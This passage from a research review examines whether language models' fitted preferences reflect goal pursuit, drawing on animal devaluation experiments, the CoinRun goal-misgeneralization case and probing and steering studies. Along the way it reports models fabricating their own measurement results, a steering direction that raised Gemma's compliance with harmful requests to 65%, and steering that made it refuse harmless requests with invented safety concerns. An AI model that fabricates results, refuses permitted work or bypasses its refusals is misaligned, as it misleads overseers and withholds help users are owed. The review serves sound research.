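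In a harder test, the researchers changed the instructions, telling each model to use particular costs. They predicted how much its decisions would improve, as measured by those costs, if its probabilities stayed the same. The predictions correlated with the actual improvements at 0.56, so the inferred costs help predict behaviour that the researchers hadn't used to estimate them.

But the method failed when the models received the true probability of illness. An expected utility maximizer should update its beliefs and keep the same priorities, but predictions based on this assumption correlated at −0.26 with the actual improvements. Even adding the model's own earlier estimate to the prompt made it behave as if deferring had lower utility. Reminding an agent of what it already believes shouldn't change what it values, so the inferred utilities seem to describe how a model decides under one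 kind of prompt and can't be its priorities in general.

### From one-off choices to games

The gap between one-off choices and behaviour in games is also wide. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* tested the models Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The models first did 15 kinds of standard choice task, such as dividing money with another person or giving up money to help the environment. They then played three games in which they could earn more for themselves, help a partner or protect the environment.

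The researchers described both sets of choices with one utility function:

U = m × [(1 − a)X + aY] − q × |X − Y| + n × E

Here X is the model's own money, Y is the partner's money and E is the effect on the environment. The weights on money, inequality and the environment are m, q and n, and a is the share of m that goes to the partner's money.

In one of the games, each player starts every round with ten tokens and can contribute some of them. If each contributed token returns 0.4 to the contributor and gives 0.8 to the partner, the contributor loses 0.6 per token. If inequality and the environment are ignored, contributing is worthwhile when 0.8a is greater than 0.6(1 − a), so a must be above about 0.43.

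On the one-off tasks, *a* was about 0.5 for all three models, so they should have contributed in this example. In the games, their *a* was close to zero, and they also gave less weight to the environment. The researchers then used the fits from the one-off tasks to predict play in the final round of each game. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more for themselves than predicted.

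How much a player contributes can depend on foresight as well as generosity. Suppose the partner copies the player's previous move. A selfish player who thinks ahead may contribute now so that the partner contributes next time, while a generous player who doesn't think ahead may contribute less than would be best for both. If the researchers assumed that players plan perfectly, they could mistake a lack of foresight for a lack of generosity.

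They therefore estimated preferences and decision-making together. In a simplified form, their model gives the probability of an action as

P = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P(planning ahead) + ω × P(looking one step ahead)] + ε/11

where ω is how often the player considers only the next step, and ε is how often it picks one of the 11 possible actions at random. The two probabilities inside the brackets are higher for actions with higher expected utility, and a further number sets how strongly. The full model also allows players to care less about later rounds and to repeat their previous move out of habit. The researchers looked for combinations of preferences and habits that gave a high probability to the moves the models actually made.

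This works only if the situations vary enough. A player who contributes when the partner copies its moves, but not when the partner always does the same thing, is probably thinking ahead. One who contributes equally in both cases is more likely to be generous. The researchers used 500 scenarios per game, with different partners, payoffs and numbers of rounds, and told the models how each partner would behave. They acknowledge that the estimates still can't uniquely separate a model's preferences from how it makes decisions. But a lack of foresight can't explain the mismatch in the final round, because there are no later rounds to plan for.

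Preferences fitted to a model's choices in one game often predicted its choices in another quite well. But in these tests the researchers had told the models what to care about, for example by describing someone who puts the environment first. A model that follows the same description in two games will seem to have the same preferences in both, so these results may show only that the models followed instructions consistently.

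The models may have been less generous in the games because a game suggests that the aim is to win. Human writing includes many players who try to earn as much as they can and many people who say they would share. A model that imitates both would be generous on a questionnaire and selfish in a game. The same behaviour could also come from a maximizer whose goal depends on the situation.

### The results side by side

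The table sets each result beside the reading it supports.

| Source | Measure of preference | Behaviour to predict | Result | Reading that gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Ackerman | Utilities fitted to A-or-B choices | Quality of writing | Preferred prize won 51.2%; no reliable gain in 28 combinations | Shallow consistency |
| Slama and colleagues | Ranking of recipients by their impact | Advice on donations | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 between the two rankings | None; the advice repeats the evaluation |
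| Slama and colleagues | The same ranking | Refusals to give advice | Correlations of 0.57 to 0.83 | Heuristic |
| Slama and colleagues | The same ranking | Accuracy on tasks | Tiny, mixed effects on simple questions; none found on harder tasks | Shallow consistency, weakly |
| Betley and colleagues | Ratings of donations from 0 to 100 | Attempts to make a payment | Correlations of 0.42 to 0.62 | Maximizer, weakly |
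| Betley and colleagues | No fit; causes labelled "good" and "bad" | Estimates that decide a donation | The most biased models helped the good cause about 90% of the time | Maximizer, though the goal may be to please the user |
| Wang and colleagues | Choices between tasks that the model then does | Other choices of the same kind | Clear preferences, with fewer cycles in more capable models | Maximizer and heuristic equally |
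| Yamin and colleagues | Costs inferred from medical decisions | The same decisions, and the effect of new instructions | Matched 61–82% of decisions, against 24–60% for stated costs; correlation of 0.56 for new cost instructions | Maximizer within one kind of prompt, but not across prompts |
| *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* | Weights fitted to one-off choices | Final rounds of games | Models earned more for themselves than predicted in every game | Shallow consistency |

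## Controlled tests of whether action depends on its outcome

A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it wants food and expects pressing to bring some, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing. In either case the rat presses reliably, and a utility function that assigns food a higher value than no food will predict what it does. To distinguish a goal from a habit, psychologists change the value of the food or the effect of the lever and check whether the pressing changes too.

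### Making the food unattractive

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then made the rats ill after eating one of the foods, so that one group came to dislike the food it had earned and the other group came to dislike the free food. Then they let the rats press the lever again, but no food came. The rats that disliked the food they had earned pressed less than the others.

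Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had learned aversions, which later tests confirmed were about equally strong. Pressing the lever had also never produced anything unpleasant. The rats must have combined two facts they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad.

Withholding the food is essential because a rat that presses out of habit could otherwise taste the pellets and learn to stop during the test. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), rats with an aversion to sucrose pressed as much as healthy rats while no pellets came, and pressed less only once the pellets returned. Before the aversion, a utility function would have fitted these rats as well as it fitted Adams and Dickinson's rats.

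An even simpler comparison uses rats with two levers, each for a different food. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* (2016), researchers let rats eat their fill of one of the foods. The rats then pressed the lever for that food less than the other lever, a difference that a general loss of appetite or energy can't explain.

An animal can fail a devaluation test and still have a goal. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) taught thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sugar water, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Half the rats received an injection that made them ill straight after drinking, and half received it six hours later, too late for them to link the illness to the sugar water. In the test, the rats injected straight after drinking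 did less of the second action than the others, but just as much of the first. In another experiment, rats that had been made ill also did less of the first action if they had tasted the sugar water again before the test. The researchers think a rat must taste the sugar water again and find that it dislikes it before it will do less of the first action. Until then, the rat may still be pursuing sugar water, based on an outdated idea of how good it is.

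### Making the action pointless

In contingency degradation, the food stays attractive but the action stops making it more likely. Psychologists measure the action's effect by the difference

ΔP = P(food if the rat presses) − P(food if it does not)

Suppose a rat gets a pellet in 10% of the seconds in which it presses and never otherwise, so ΔP is 0.1. The experimenter then starts delivering free pellets in 10% of the other seconds as well. Now ΔP is zero, although food follows pressing as often as before. A rat that presses to get food should stop, since it would get food just as often without pressing. If pressing is a habit that grows stronger whenever food follows it, the rat should keep pressing.

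Together, the two tests check whether an agent responds to changes in how good the outcome is and in what the action does, which is what goal-directed optimization requires. People usually pass. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) reports that five attempts to give healthy people habits through very long training all failed. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, however, more often kept responding for outcomes after experimenters told them the outcomes were now worthless.

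### Maximizing or following the better rate

An animal that passes both tests acts for an outcome, but it may not be getting as much of that outcome as it could. Many animals seem to follow a simpler policy called melioration, which means moving to whichever option currently pays at the higher rate and ignoring how the choice affects later rates. *The active time model of concurrent choice* explains how this leads to a well-known regularity, the matching law. An animal that meliorates stops moving when both options pay equally per minute:

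R₁/T₁ = R₂/T₂

where R is the number of rewards from an option and T is the time spent on it. Rearranged, this gives T₁/T₂ = R₁/R₂, so the animal divides its time in the same proportion as its rewards.

In many environments this policy is nearly as good as maximizing. In the simulations of *Matching provides efficient decisions* (2024), agents that matched earned 90% of the possible maximum on average, and 92% after one more adjustment. So an ordinary record of choices will rarely distinguish a meliorator from a maximizer. To tell them apart, psychologists had to build situations in which the two policies lead to opposite choices.

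Vaughan (1981), in *Melioration, matching, and maximization*, designed such a test for pigeons with two keys. In the first condition, melioration and maximization both predicted that the pigeons would spend between 12.5% and 25% of their time on the right key, and they did. Vaughan then changed the rewards so that melioration predicted a shift to between 75% and 87.5%, which would give the pigeons substantially less food, and all three shifted. The replication database FORRT's *Melioration, Matching, and Maximization* lists a successful 2018 replication, in which most of the pigeons followed the local rates of reward.

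People can make the same mistake. *Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) describes an earlier study in which 17 people had ten minutes to choose repeatedly between two keys, earning two cents per choice. They had to wait after each choice. The wait was always two seconds shorter after the "fast" key than after the other key, but both waits grew longer the more often they had pressed the fast key in their last ten choices.

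Suppose someone who never uses the fast key waits 6 seconds each time, and every fast press among the last ten adds half a second to each wait. A single fast press saves 2 seconds now but adds 5 seconds over the next ten choices. Someone who always presses the fast key waits 6 + 5 − 2 = 9 seconds per choice and earns two-thirds as much as someone who never does, the same ratio as in the real experiment. None of the 17 people found the best strategy. All but one pressed the fast key more often than the slow one, and more than 40% of them pressed it at least nine times out of ten.

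Herrnstein and colleagues then looked for when people do better. When choices changed how long a coin took to fall, people made the short-sighted choice almost 80% of the time. When similar choices changed the coin's value, which appeared on the screen, people chose short-sightedly about 30% of the time. On a scale from 0 for pure melioration to 1 for perfect maximizing, another group scored 0.81 when the payoff depended on their last 6 choices and 0.67 when it depended on the last 20. People seem to maximize when they can see the delayed effect of their choices and otherwise follow the better rate.

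These people presumably wanted the money, so failing to maximize isn't evidence that someone has no goal. But if a utility function fitted to their key presses rated the fast key above the slow one, it would correctly predict at least 90% of many people's choices while misleadingly suggesting that they valued the key that left them with less money.

### Replies from the maximizers

Prelec (1982) argued that animals ignore marginal rewards, the extra reward that a little more time on each option would bring. Any maximizer has to respond to marginal rewards, so the argument threatens every theory on which animals maximize some kind of value. In *Matching versus maximizing*, Kagel, Battalio and Green replied that the argument had several flaws and presented data that they thought maximizing explained better.

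A more specific reply is that animals may value rest as well as food. Many of the experiments on matching gave animals one option that provided food after a number of responses and another that provided it after some time had passed. The first requires steady work, while the second lets a pigeon do other things between pecks. Green, Rachlin and Hanson, in *Matching and Maximizing with Concurrent Ratio-Interval Schedules*, objected that a pigeon that values its leisure could get less food than possible and still be maximizing. They changed the procedure to deal with this. Herrnstein and colleagues interpreted the results as showing that the pigeons spent too much time on one option to get the most food, but less than melioration predicted.

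I think the leisure reply is fair, but theorists shouldn't be free to choose a new value of rest for every experiment, because some value will usually make the animal a maximizer. The reply can be tested by estimating the value of rest in one experiment and using it to predict behaviour in another. It also doesn't explain the human results. In one of Herrnstein and colleagues' experiments, every falling coin cost the player a cent, so the best strategy also required the fewest key presses. When the fall times depended on the last ten choices, people still scored only 0.39 in the first round and 0.13 in the second on the scale from melioration to maximizing.

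### Moving the coin

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported what became the standard example of this problem in AI. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles and avoids enemies to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward for getting the coin, which was always at the right end of the level. After training, the researchers put the coin somewhere else. The agent still dealt skilfully with the obstacles, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

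During training, "get the coin" and "get to the end" were perfectly correlated, so a utility function based on either would have predicted the agent's moves equally well. Testing on thousands of new levels would not have distinguished the two functions as long as the coin stayed at the end. A single level with the coin moved was more informative. The agent could see the coin in its new place, so it had the information it needed to go there.

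The result refutes the claim that the agent was pursuing the coin. The agent may still have had the goal of reaching the end of the level, or it may just have learned to move right whenever the way was clear. To tell which, someone would have to put the end of the level on the left, or make the right-hand path lead into a loop. An agent trying to reach the end would turn around, while one that had just learned to move right would keep going right.

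Utilities fitted to A-or-B answers have the same weakness, because the outcome with less poverty is nearly always the one most people would call better news. A researcher who labels the fitted number "utility of less poverty" can't tell from those answers whether it reflects poverty or good news in general, just as someone who has only seen levels with the coin at the end can't tell whether the agent is seeking the coin or the end of the level.

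### Changing what actions do

Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into a general test by defining an agent as a system that would adapt its way of acting if its actions affected the world differently. They separate ordinary events, such as where the mouse goes and whether it gets the cheese, from the rules that govern those events, such as how slippery the ice is and how the mouse decides where to go. The test is to change one of the world's rules and see whether the mouse's way of deciding changes in response.

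In the example of the mouse on the icy floor, suppose the cheese is still on the right with probability 0.9, but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse ends up on its chosen side only a quarter of the time. Going right now gets the cheese with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, and going left gets it with probability 0.70. The cheese is as likely to be on the right as before, but a mouse that wants it and knows about the ice should start choosing left. Changing the ice in this way closely resembles contingency degradation. Making the cheese poisonous would be equivalent to devaluation.

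The definition is limited in practice, according to MacDermott and colleagues, because a person has to decide by hand which variables are events and which are rules, and because it gives only a yes-or-no answer. It is also unclear what to count as the system. If Langosco and colleagues had trained their agent in a game where the buttons for left and right were swapped, it would have learned different moves, so the agent and its training process, taken together, adapt. But if the buttons were swapped after training ended, the network might keep pressing the old one. Likewise, a chatbot could behave as it does because a process selected for certain results, yet no longer respond to those results itself.

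### How fully a model uses its abilities

An agent may fail to reach a goal because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities:

GD = (actual result − random result)/(best result within its abilities − random result)

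All three results are averages. A score of 1 means the model does as well as it can, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high, so two random blocks average 15 cm. Suppose a model measures blocks well enough to average 17 cm, but its towers average 16.5 cm. It gains 1.5 cm over random choice when it could have gained 2 cm, so it scores 1.5/2 = 0.75. A model that also averages 16.5 cm, but measures too inaccurately to do better, scores 1.

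The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10% of the block's height. A model that measures a 9 cm block and an 8.5 cm block once each will misjudge which is taller about 34% of the time. If it averages nine measurements of each, that falls to about 11%. The researchers tested each model's measuring as a separate task, then ran simulations with the errors it made there to estimate how tall its towers should have been.

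They did the same with three harder tasks. In the first, the model was given the heights of the blocks and had to divide them into two towers of nearly equal height. In the second, it also had to build the towers, while 20% of its actions went wrong at random and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The third was the same as the second, except that the model wasn't given the heights in advance.

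No model scored a clear 1 on the two tasks with unknown heights, even though there were at most five blocks. Every model measured less when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The models ranked similarly across tasks, and mostly also in a separate test of whether they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the score measures a fairly stable property of a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still worse than what it could have built.

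Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-3.5, in March and April 2025. They excluded models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the results of their own measurements. The scores are therefore weak evidence about current models, which usually reason this way and can work on one task for hours.

The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be lazy, or it may be pursuing another goal that training rewarded, such as giving a short answer. A model with a perfect score does what users ask, but it may not want any of the outcomes that its fitted utilities rank highly. In Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition, models improved their work when asked to try harder but not when a preferred outcome was at stake.

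### Agents in changed surroundings

Newer experiments test more directly whether a language model's actions follow a goal when the surroundings change. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through grids with walls to reach a goal square. They then reflected the grids, rotated them, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes required different moves, so an agent that had only learned to move to the right would have failed, but the model's performance did not differ significantly on any measure.

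The researchers also put a key in the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model picked up the key in all 100 runs and reached the goal. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Three-quarters of its wrong moves in those grids were towards the key. When two routes were equally short, it took the one with the useless key about two-thirds of the time.

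A model following a rule such as "collect every key" would have fetched the key in every run, so the drop from 100% to 17% is good evidence that the model mostly fetched the key because it was useful. The remaining 17% looks more like a habit, perhaps learned from games and stories in which keys turn out to matter. The result is evidence that the model pursued a goal the researchers had set, but it doesn't show whether the model cares about poverty.

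Other agents adapt less well. In Wang, Hager and colleagues' *Hell or High Water* (2025), agents had to combine functions from a set of more than four thousand, and some of the functions they needed stopped working. The agents could often find the right function, but they struggled to form a backup plan when it failed, even when the researchers gave them few alternatives to search through. This resembles a rat that keeps pressing a lever that no longer works, but an agent that wants to finish the task would also get stuck if it couldn't think of another way.

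In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), players could leave their current goal for a better one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those. This persistence might be a habit, or it might be a strong commitment to finishing what it started, which is a kind of goal.

Training with rewards could make models more habitual, because a familiar action is usually the one that earned the reward. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested this on small language models trained from scratch on the moves of an ideal player. Before reward training, the models switched to another action after a failure about as often as the ideal player would. Whether reward training then made them persist with failed actions depended on how often they already tried the right action and succeeded with it, since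 rewards can only strengthen actions a model takes.

### Changing value without changing words

When researchers tell a language model that an outcome has become worthless, the model may respond as people in its training text would. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) avoids this problem with an experiment that resembles devaluation. OLMo-2-32B read about visits to two zones, and during one visit the researchers pushed its internal activity towards a pleasant or an unpleasant state without changing the text. This affected which zone the model later preferred. The effect was small after training on example answers and appeared mainly during a later stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers.

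A fixed association between words and choices can't explain the result, because the words didn't change. But the model also predicted that a third person, who had never been to either zone, would have the same preference. It seems to have stored the value as a fact about the zone, much as people might know that a restaurant is good without wanting to go there. And when the model could give itself the pleasant state, it did so no more often than when the option did nothing. An agent trying to maximize its own pleasant states should have taken the option.

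In an experiment that resembles contingency degradation, *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) trained pairs of identical copies of a small model. In one design, the first copy received a reward with probability 0.9 after the right answer and 0.1 after any other, so ΔP was 0.8. The second copy received the same rewards as the first, whatever it answered. In a stricter version, which Schulz and Scheuber summarize, both copies also carried out the same actions. The copies with control later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs. Control over rewards therefore affected later learning, but the experiment doesn't test whether a trained model stops acting when its actions no longer affect its rewards.

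### A devaluation test for language models

Schulz and Scheuber describe how to run a true devaluation test on a language-model agent. They would reward the agent for certain responses to certain cues, training one copy briefly and an identical copy at length. Then they would make an outcome worthless, either by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent. During the test, the agent would get no feedback, just as the rats got no food. If habits build up through repetition, only the copy with long training should keep responding. They would also give an untrained copy the whole training history in words. If it behaved the same way, reading about the training would be enough to produce the result.

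They haven't run the experiment, and no one seems to have published one. They designed it to test whether rewards can create a habit, but researchers could adapt it to test the fitted utilities of an existing model, as follows.

Suppose a model's A-or-B answers give a higher utility to 100 vaccine doses for a clinic than to 100 textbooks for a school. An experimenter could give the model two unlabelled tools, red and blue, and let it learn by using them that red sends vaccines and blue sends textbooks. The deliveries should be real, so that nobody can object that the model knew nothing was at stake. Later, as part of an unrelated task, the model would read that the clinic's refrigerator has failed and all its vaccines are spoiling. It would then use the tools again without being told what arrives. Some copies of the model would instead read about a refrigerator failure at a different clinic,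 which serves the same purpose as the aversion to free food in Adams and Dickinson's control group. In a third condition, the model would read that the government will supply any doses the model doesn't send, so the clinic gets 100 either way.

| Reading | The clinic's vaccines spoil | Another clinic's vaccines spoil | The clinic gets vaccines anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | Switches to blue | Stays with red | Switches to blue |
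| Heuristic, such as "health before education" | Stays with red | Stays with red | Stays with red |
| Imitation | Does what people in similar stories do | Does what people in similar stories do | Does what people in similar stories do |
| Shallow consistency | Changes its A-or-B answers but not its use of the tools | Changes neither | Changes its A-or-B answers but not its use of the tools |

Afterwards, the researchers should ask the model which tool sends what and whether the vaccines are still good. A model that keeps choosing red may, like Balleine's rats, not have connected the news with the tool. The researchers should also change the value in more than one way. In *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026), two reasonable edits to the past rewards of a simulated chooser with a known formula had effects of different sizes.

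Imitation is the hardest explanation to separate from goal pursuit, because most people would also stop sending vaccines to a broken refrigerator. Schulz and Scheuber suggest asking models from other developers to predict what a person would do in the test and what a model would do. If their predictions are correct, the test can't distinguish a goal from a continuation of familiar text. Choosing outcomes that the tested model ranks differently from people would therefore help. If the model still switched when doing so would lead to an outcome it ranks higher, it would be acting on its own ranking. If it switched only where people would, it could still meet the definition of an agent in that situation, but its fitted utilities would not have improved the prediction.

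The refrigerator could also fail partially, which allows a more exact test. Say the fitted utilities, measured from a delivery that does no good, are 1.2 for the vaccines and 0.8 for the textbooks. If each shipment has a probability p of arriving in good condition, and is otherwise worthless, a maximizer should prefer red as long as

1.2 × p > 0.8

and switch to blue when p falls below two-thirds. If the textbooks had a utility of 0.4, it should switch at one-third. A researcher could calculate such switching points for many pairs of outcomes from A-or-B answers alone, and publish them before the model touches a tool.

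## Evidence from inside the system

Two models could switch tools at exactly the points a researcher calculated, but for different reasons. With a neural network, researchers can also measure and change the activity behind a choice, which is much harder with a brain.

Consider the mouse on the icy floor again. To choose its turn as a maximizer would, it needs a value for each outcome, say 1 for cheese and 0 for no cheese. It also needs a model of what its actions lead to, such as a 70% chance of cheese if it goes right and 30% if it goes left. Finally, it needs a process that uses both to select an action, for example by computing

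score(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome if the mouse takes the action) × value(outcome)

and taking the action with the higher score. Here the scores are 0.7 for right and 0.3 for left, so the mouse goes right.

Suppose we could change the mouse's internal value for cheese to −1. The scores would become −0.7 for right and −0.3 for left, so the mouse should go left. Swapping the two probabilities instead should also send it left. Doing both should send it right again, because the scores would then be −0.3 for right and −0.7 for left. This last result would be especially good evidence because it is hard to get unless the mouse combines values with predictions.

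Every interpretation of a network's consistent choices predicts that it represents a value for each outcome, so finding that representation is not enough on its own to show that the network pursues goals. To answer thousands of A-or-B questions consistently, a network has to compute something about each outcome that determines its answer, whether or not the outcome is one of its goals. Thurstone's cylinder-lifters, for example, must have had signals in their nervous systems that tracked weight.

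### Reading utilities from a model's activity

Mazeika and colleagues looked for values represented inside language models. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and revises the list layer by layer. The researchers trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of these numbers, to produce each outcome's mean and variance in the Thurstonian formula. They then checked how well these means and variances predicted the model's choices. The best probe was more accurate in larger models, where it predicted choices almost as accurately as utilities fitted directly to those choices.

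Part of this rise with scale may occur because larger models' fitted utilities, which are the probe's targets, contain less noise and are easier to predict. A weighted sum of several thousand numbers can match almost any 500 targets, so if the test only put outcomes from the probe's training data into new pairs, the probe could have done well by memorizing those outcomes' utilities.

The probe may also be measuring how pleasant a text sounds. Most descriptions of good outcomes use pleasant words, so tone and utility will usually match. A better test would use outcomes where they differ, such as a beloved entertainer winning an election after poisoning her rivals, or a drab committee approving a cheap malaria vaccine. If the probe rated the vaccine higher, tone could not explain it. But the probe might still be measuring the model's opinion of the news rather than what the model wants.

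Mazeika and colleagues compare their result with value signals in other species. They cite a 2014 study in which William Stauffer and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in monkeys responded to unexpected juice in line with utilities estimated from the monkeys' choices between gambles. The monkeys drank the juice, but even in their case the signal is only one of the three parts.

### A direction that predicts which task a model picks

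Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, started from choices between tasks. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B saw two tasks at a time and chose which one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included ordinary user requests, competition maths and harmful requests. The researchers fitted a utility to each task, then trained a probe of the form

predicted utility = w · x + b

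where x is the model's activity at the end of the user's message, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. They call w the preference vector.

On 1,000 tasks the probe had never seen, its predictions correlated with Gemma's fitted utilities at 0.87. On a topic left out of the training entirely, the correlation was still 0.83. For Qwen, the figures were 0.94 and 0.87. Memorization can't explain these results, but the probe could still be detecting features such as "this is a maths problem", which would predict utility because Gemma tends to choose maths tasks.

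As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on a separate network that encodes the content of texts, and that probe predicted the utilities less well. An earlier report from the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, includes a similar comparison. On unfamiliar topics, the correlation was 0.82 for Gemma, 0.63 for a version of Gemma that had only been pretrained, and 0.35 for a small text encoder. Much of the signal was therefore there before anyone trained the model to be an assistant.

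The more convincing controls keep the task the same and change the preference. When Gilg and colleagues added sentences such as "You adore cheese" to the prompt, Gemma chose cheese-related tasks more or less often, and the changes in the probe's score had a correlation of 0.95 with those shifts. In a subtler version, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography, and the probe identified the matching task from 50 candidates in 36 of 40 comparisons.

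They also told Gemma to play an evil character. By default, the probe scored harmful answers 4.52 points below harmless ones. For the evil character, it scored them 1.15 points higher, while the text encoder still scored them lower. This is good evidence that the probe doesn't only measure pleasant wording. However, the scores reversed cleanly only in Gemma, and only when the probe read the end of a finished answer. At the end of the user's message, and in Qwen, the gap only shrank.

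### What steering adds

A probe can be perfectly accurate even if the network never uses the quantity the probe reads. Warming a thermometer with your hand doesn't affect the heating, but warming a thermostat's sensor turns it off. Steering is a way to test whether the network uses the quantity. Researchers shift the network's activity along the probe's direction, w, while the network is running and watch whether its choice changes. For example, if w is (2, −1) and the activity is (3, 1), the probe's score is 5, ignoring the constant. Adding half of w changes the activity to (4, 0.5) and the score to 7.5.

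Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector to Gemma's activity on the words of one task and subtracted it on the words of the other. The push was at most 6% of the typical size of the activity. Across 150 pairs of tasks, the probability of choosing a task rose from about 1% with the strongest push against it to about 99% with the strongest push towards it. Pushes of the same size in a random direction had no effect. Pushing on only one of the tasks changed the probability by roughly half as much as pushing on both.

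The researchers chose the 6% limit after looking at the results, so the extreme figures somewhat overstate the effect. In the earlier report, steering shifted choices by only about 17%, even on pairs where Gemma was already undecided. The difference probably comes from the choice of layer, since steering worked best at layer 23 in the later study and the earlier report took its vector from layer 31.

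The vector can control Gemma's choices, but Gemma may not normally depend on it. When Gilg and colleagues removed the vector from Gemma's activity, 98–99% of its choices stayed the same. Removing a random direction changed more of them, up to a quarter. Either Gemma can choose using other directions, or removing one direction out of 5,376 is too small a change to have much effect. Steering barely worked in Qwen, even though the probe was more accurate there than in Gemma. In a pilot with ten pairs, the swing in Qwen was 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma.

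It is also unclear what the vector represents. Pushing Gemma strongly towards it raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, while pushing strongly away made Gemma refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns. These results would make sense if the vector measured how acceptable a request seems, which may differ from how much the model wants to do the task. But acceptability can't explain all of this behaviour, because Gemma also turned down some work as beneath it when pushed strongly towards the vector.

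### One vector for opposed characters

Gilg and colleagues had Gemma play six characters other than its default assistant, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character, and steered all of them with the vector trained on the default assistant. On average, the probability of choosing the favoured task went from about 5% to about 95%. They could also make the evil character pick a harmless task over a harmful one, which counts against the idea that the vector just makes Gemma follow its instructions more closely.

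The characters share less when the probe is used to predict their utilities. The evil character's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. The assistant's probe, applied to Gemma's activity while it played the evil character, predicted that character's utilities with a correlation of +0.24. Because this correlation is positive, the probe isn't simply tracking the assistant's preferences, but it predicts the evil character's only weakly. When the researchers trained a sadistic character into Qwen instead of describing it in the prompt, the probe's predictions hardly carried over (−0.10 in one direction and +0.05 in the other).

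The vector therefore works more like a scale than a fixed set of values. Gemma can use it to represent the preferences of whichever character it is playing. Gilg and colleagues looked for a common set of preferences underlying all the characters and found no clear sign of one. On the maximizer reading, the fitted utilities would then belong to a character rather than to the model as a whole.

Another experiment gives a rough idea of how Gemma chooses between tasks. The researchers ran the same pair of tasks in both orders and copied Gemma's activity at the end of the user's message from one run to the other. This flipped the choice in 57% of cases. Copying worked only in a band of layers after the ones where steering worked, so Gemma seems to evaluate the tasks first and then store a decision. Part of that decision is just the position of the chosen task, first or second, because copying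 still flipped the choice about 31% of the time when the second run contained two unrelated tasks.

Gemma thus has something like a value that can help select an action. The experiment doesn't require Gemma to model the consequences of its actions, because the prompt states both options and Gemma only has to name one and start on it.

### Maps and plans in a language-model agent

Arghal and colleagues studied both the behavior and the internal activity of an agent, GPT-OSS-20B. The agent handled rotated and reflected grids well and usually ignored a useless key. The researchers also tried to decode a map of the grid and the agent's upcoming moves from its internal activity.

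To recover the map, a probe took the model's activity from just before the model began to reason, along with a square's coordinates, and predicted what was in that square. A small nonlinear network got about 70% of squares right. On grids where it got 76%, a linear probe got only 39%. Even on the largest grids (15 by 15), the decoded positions of the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average, though the walls were much less clear.

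The researchers then worked out the optimal moves on each decoded map, and on average 82.5% of the agent's moves were among them. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, 58% would have been optimal on the decoded map, so Arghal and colleagues suggest that many mistakes come from an imprecise map rather than a lack of interest in the goal. Some mistakes would also be optimal on an unrelated map by chance, since two of the four moves are optimal in an open grid with the goal off to one corner, and usually one is in a maze. But 88% of mistakes in sparse grids and 37% in full mazes were optimal on the decoded maps, which seems to be more than chance would produce.

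The agent's moves fitted the real grid better than they fitted the decoded map, at about 87% against 82.5%. An agent can't consistently navigate better than its own information allows, so the probe must have missed some of that information. The model can look back at the text of the grid at any point, so it doesn't need a complete map in the few places where the researchers looked. The decoded map also became less accurate after the model had reasoned, falling from 75% of squares right to 60% just before it moved.

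Plans showed the opposite change, at least for the next move. A decoder predicted that move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% of the time afterwards. Before the model reasoned, the decoder predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would do so 0.1% of the time, but it is a weak baseline because paths often run straight for several squares, so guessing the same move repeatedly would do better.

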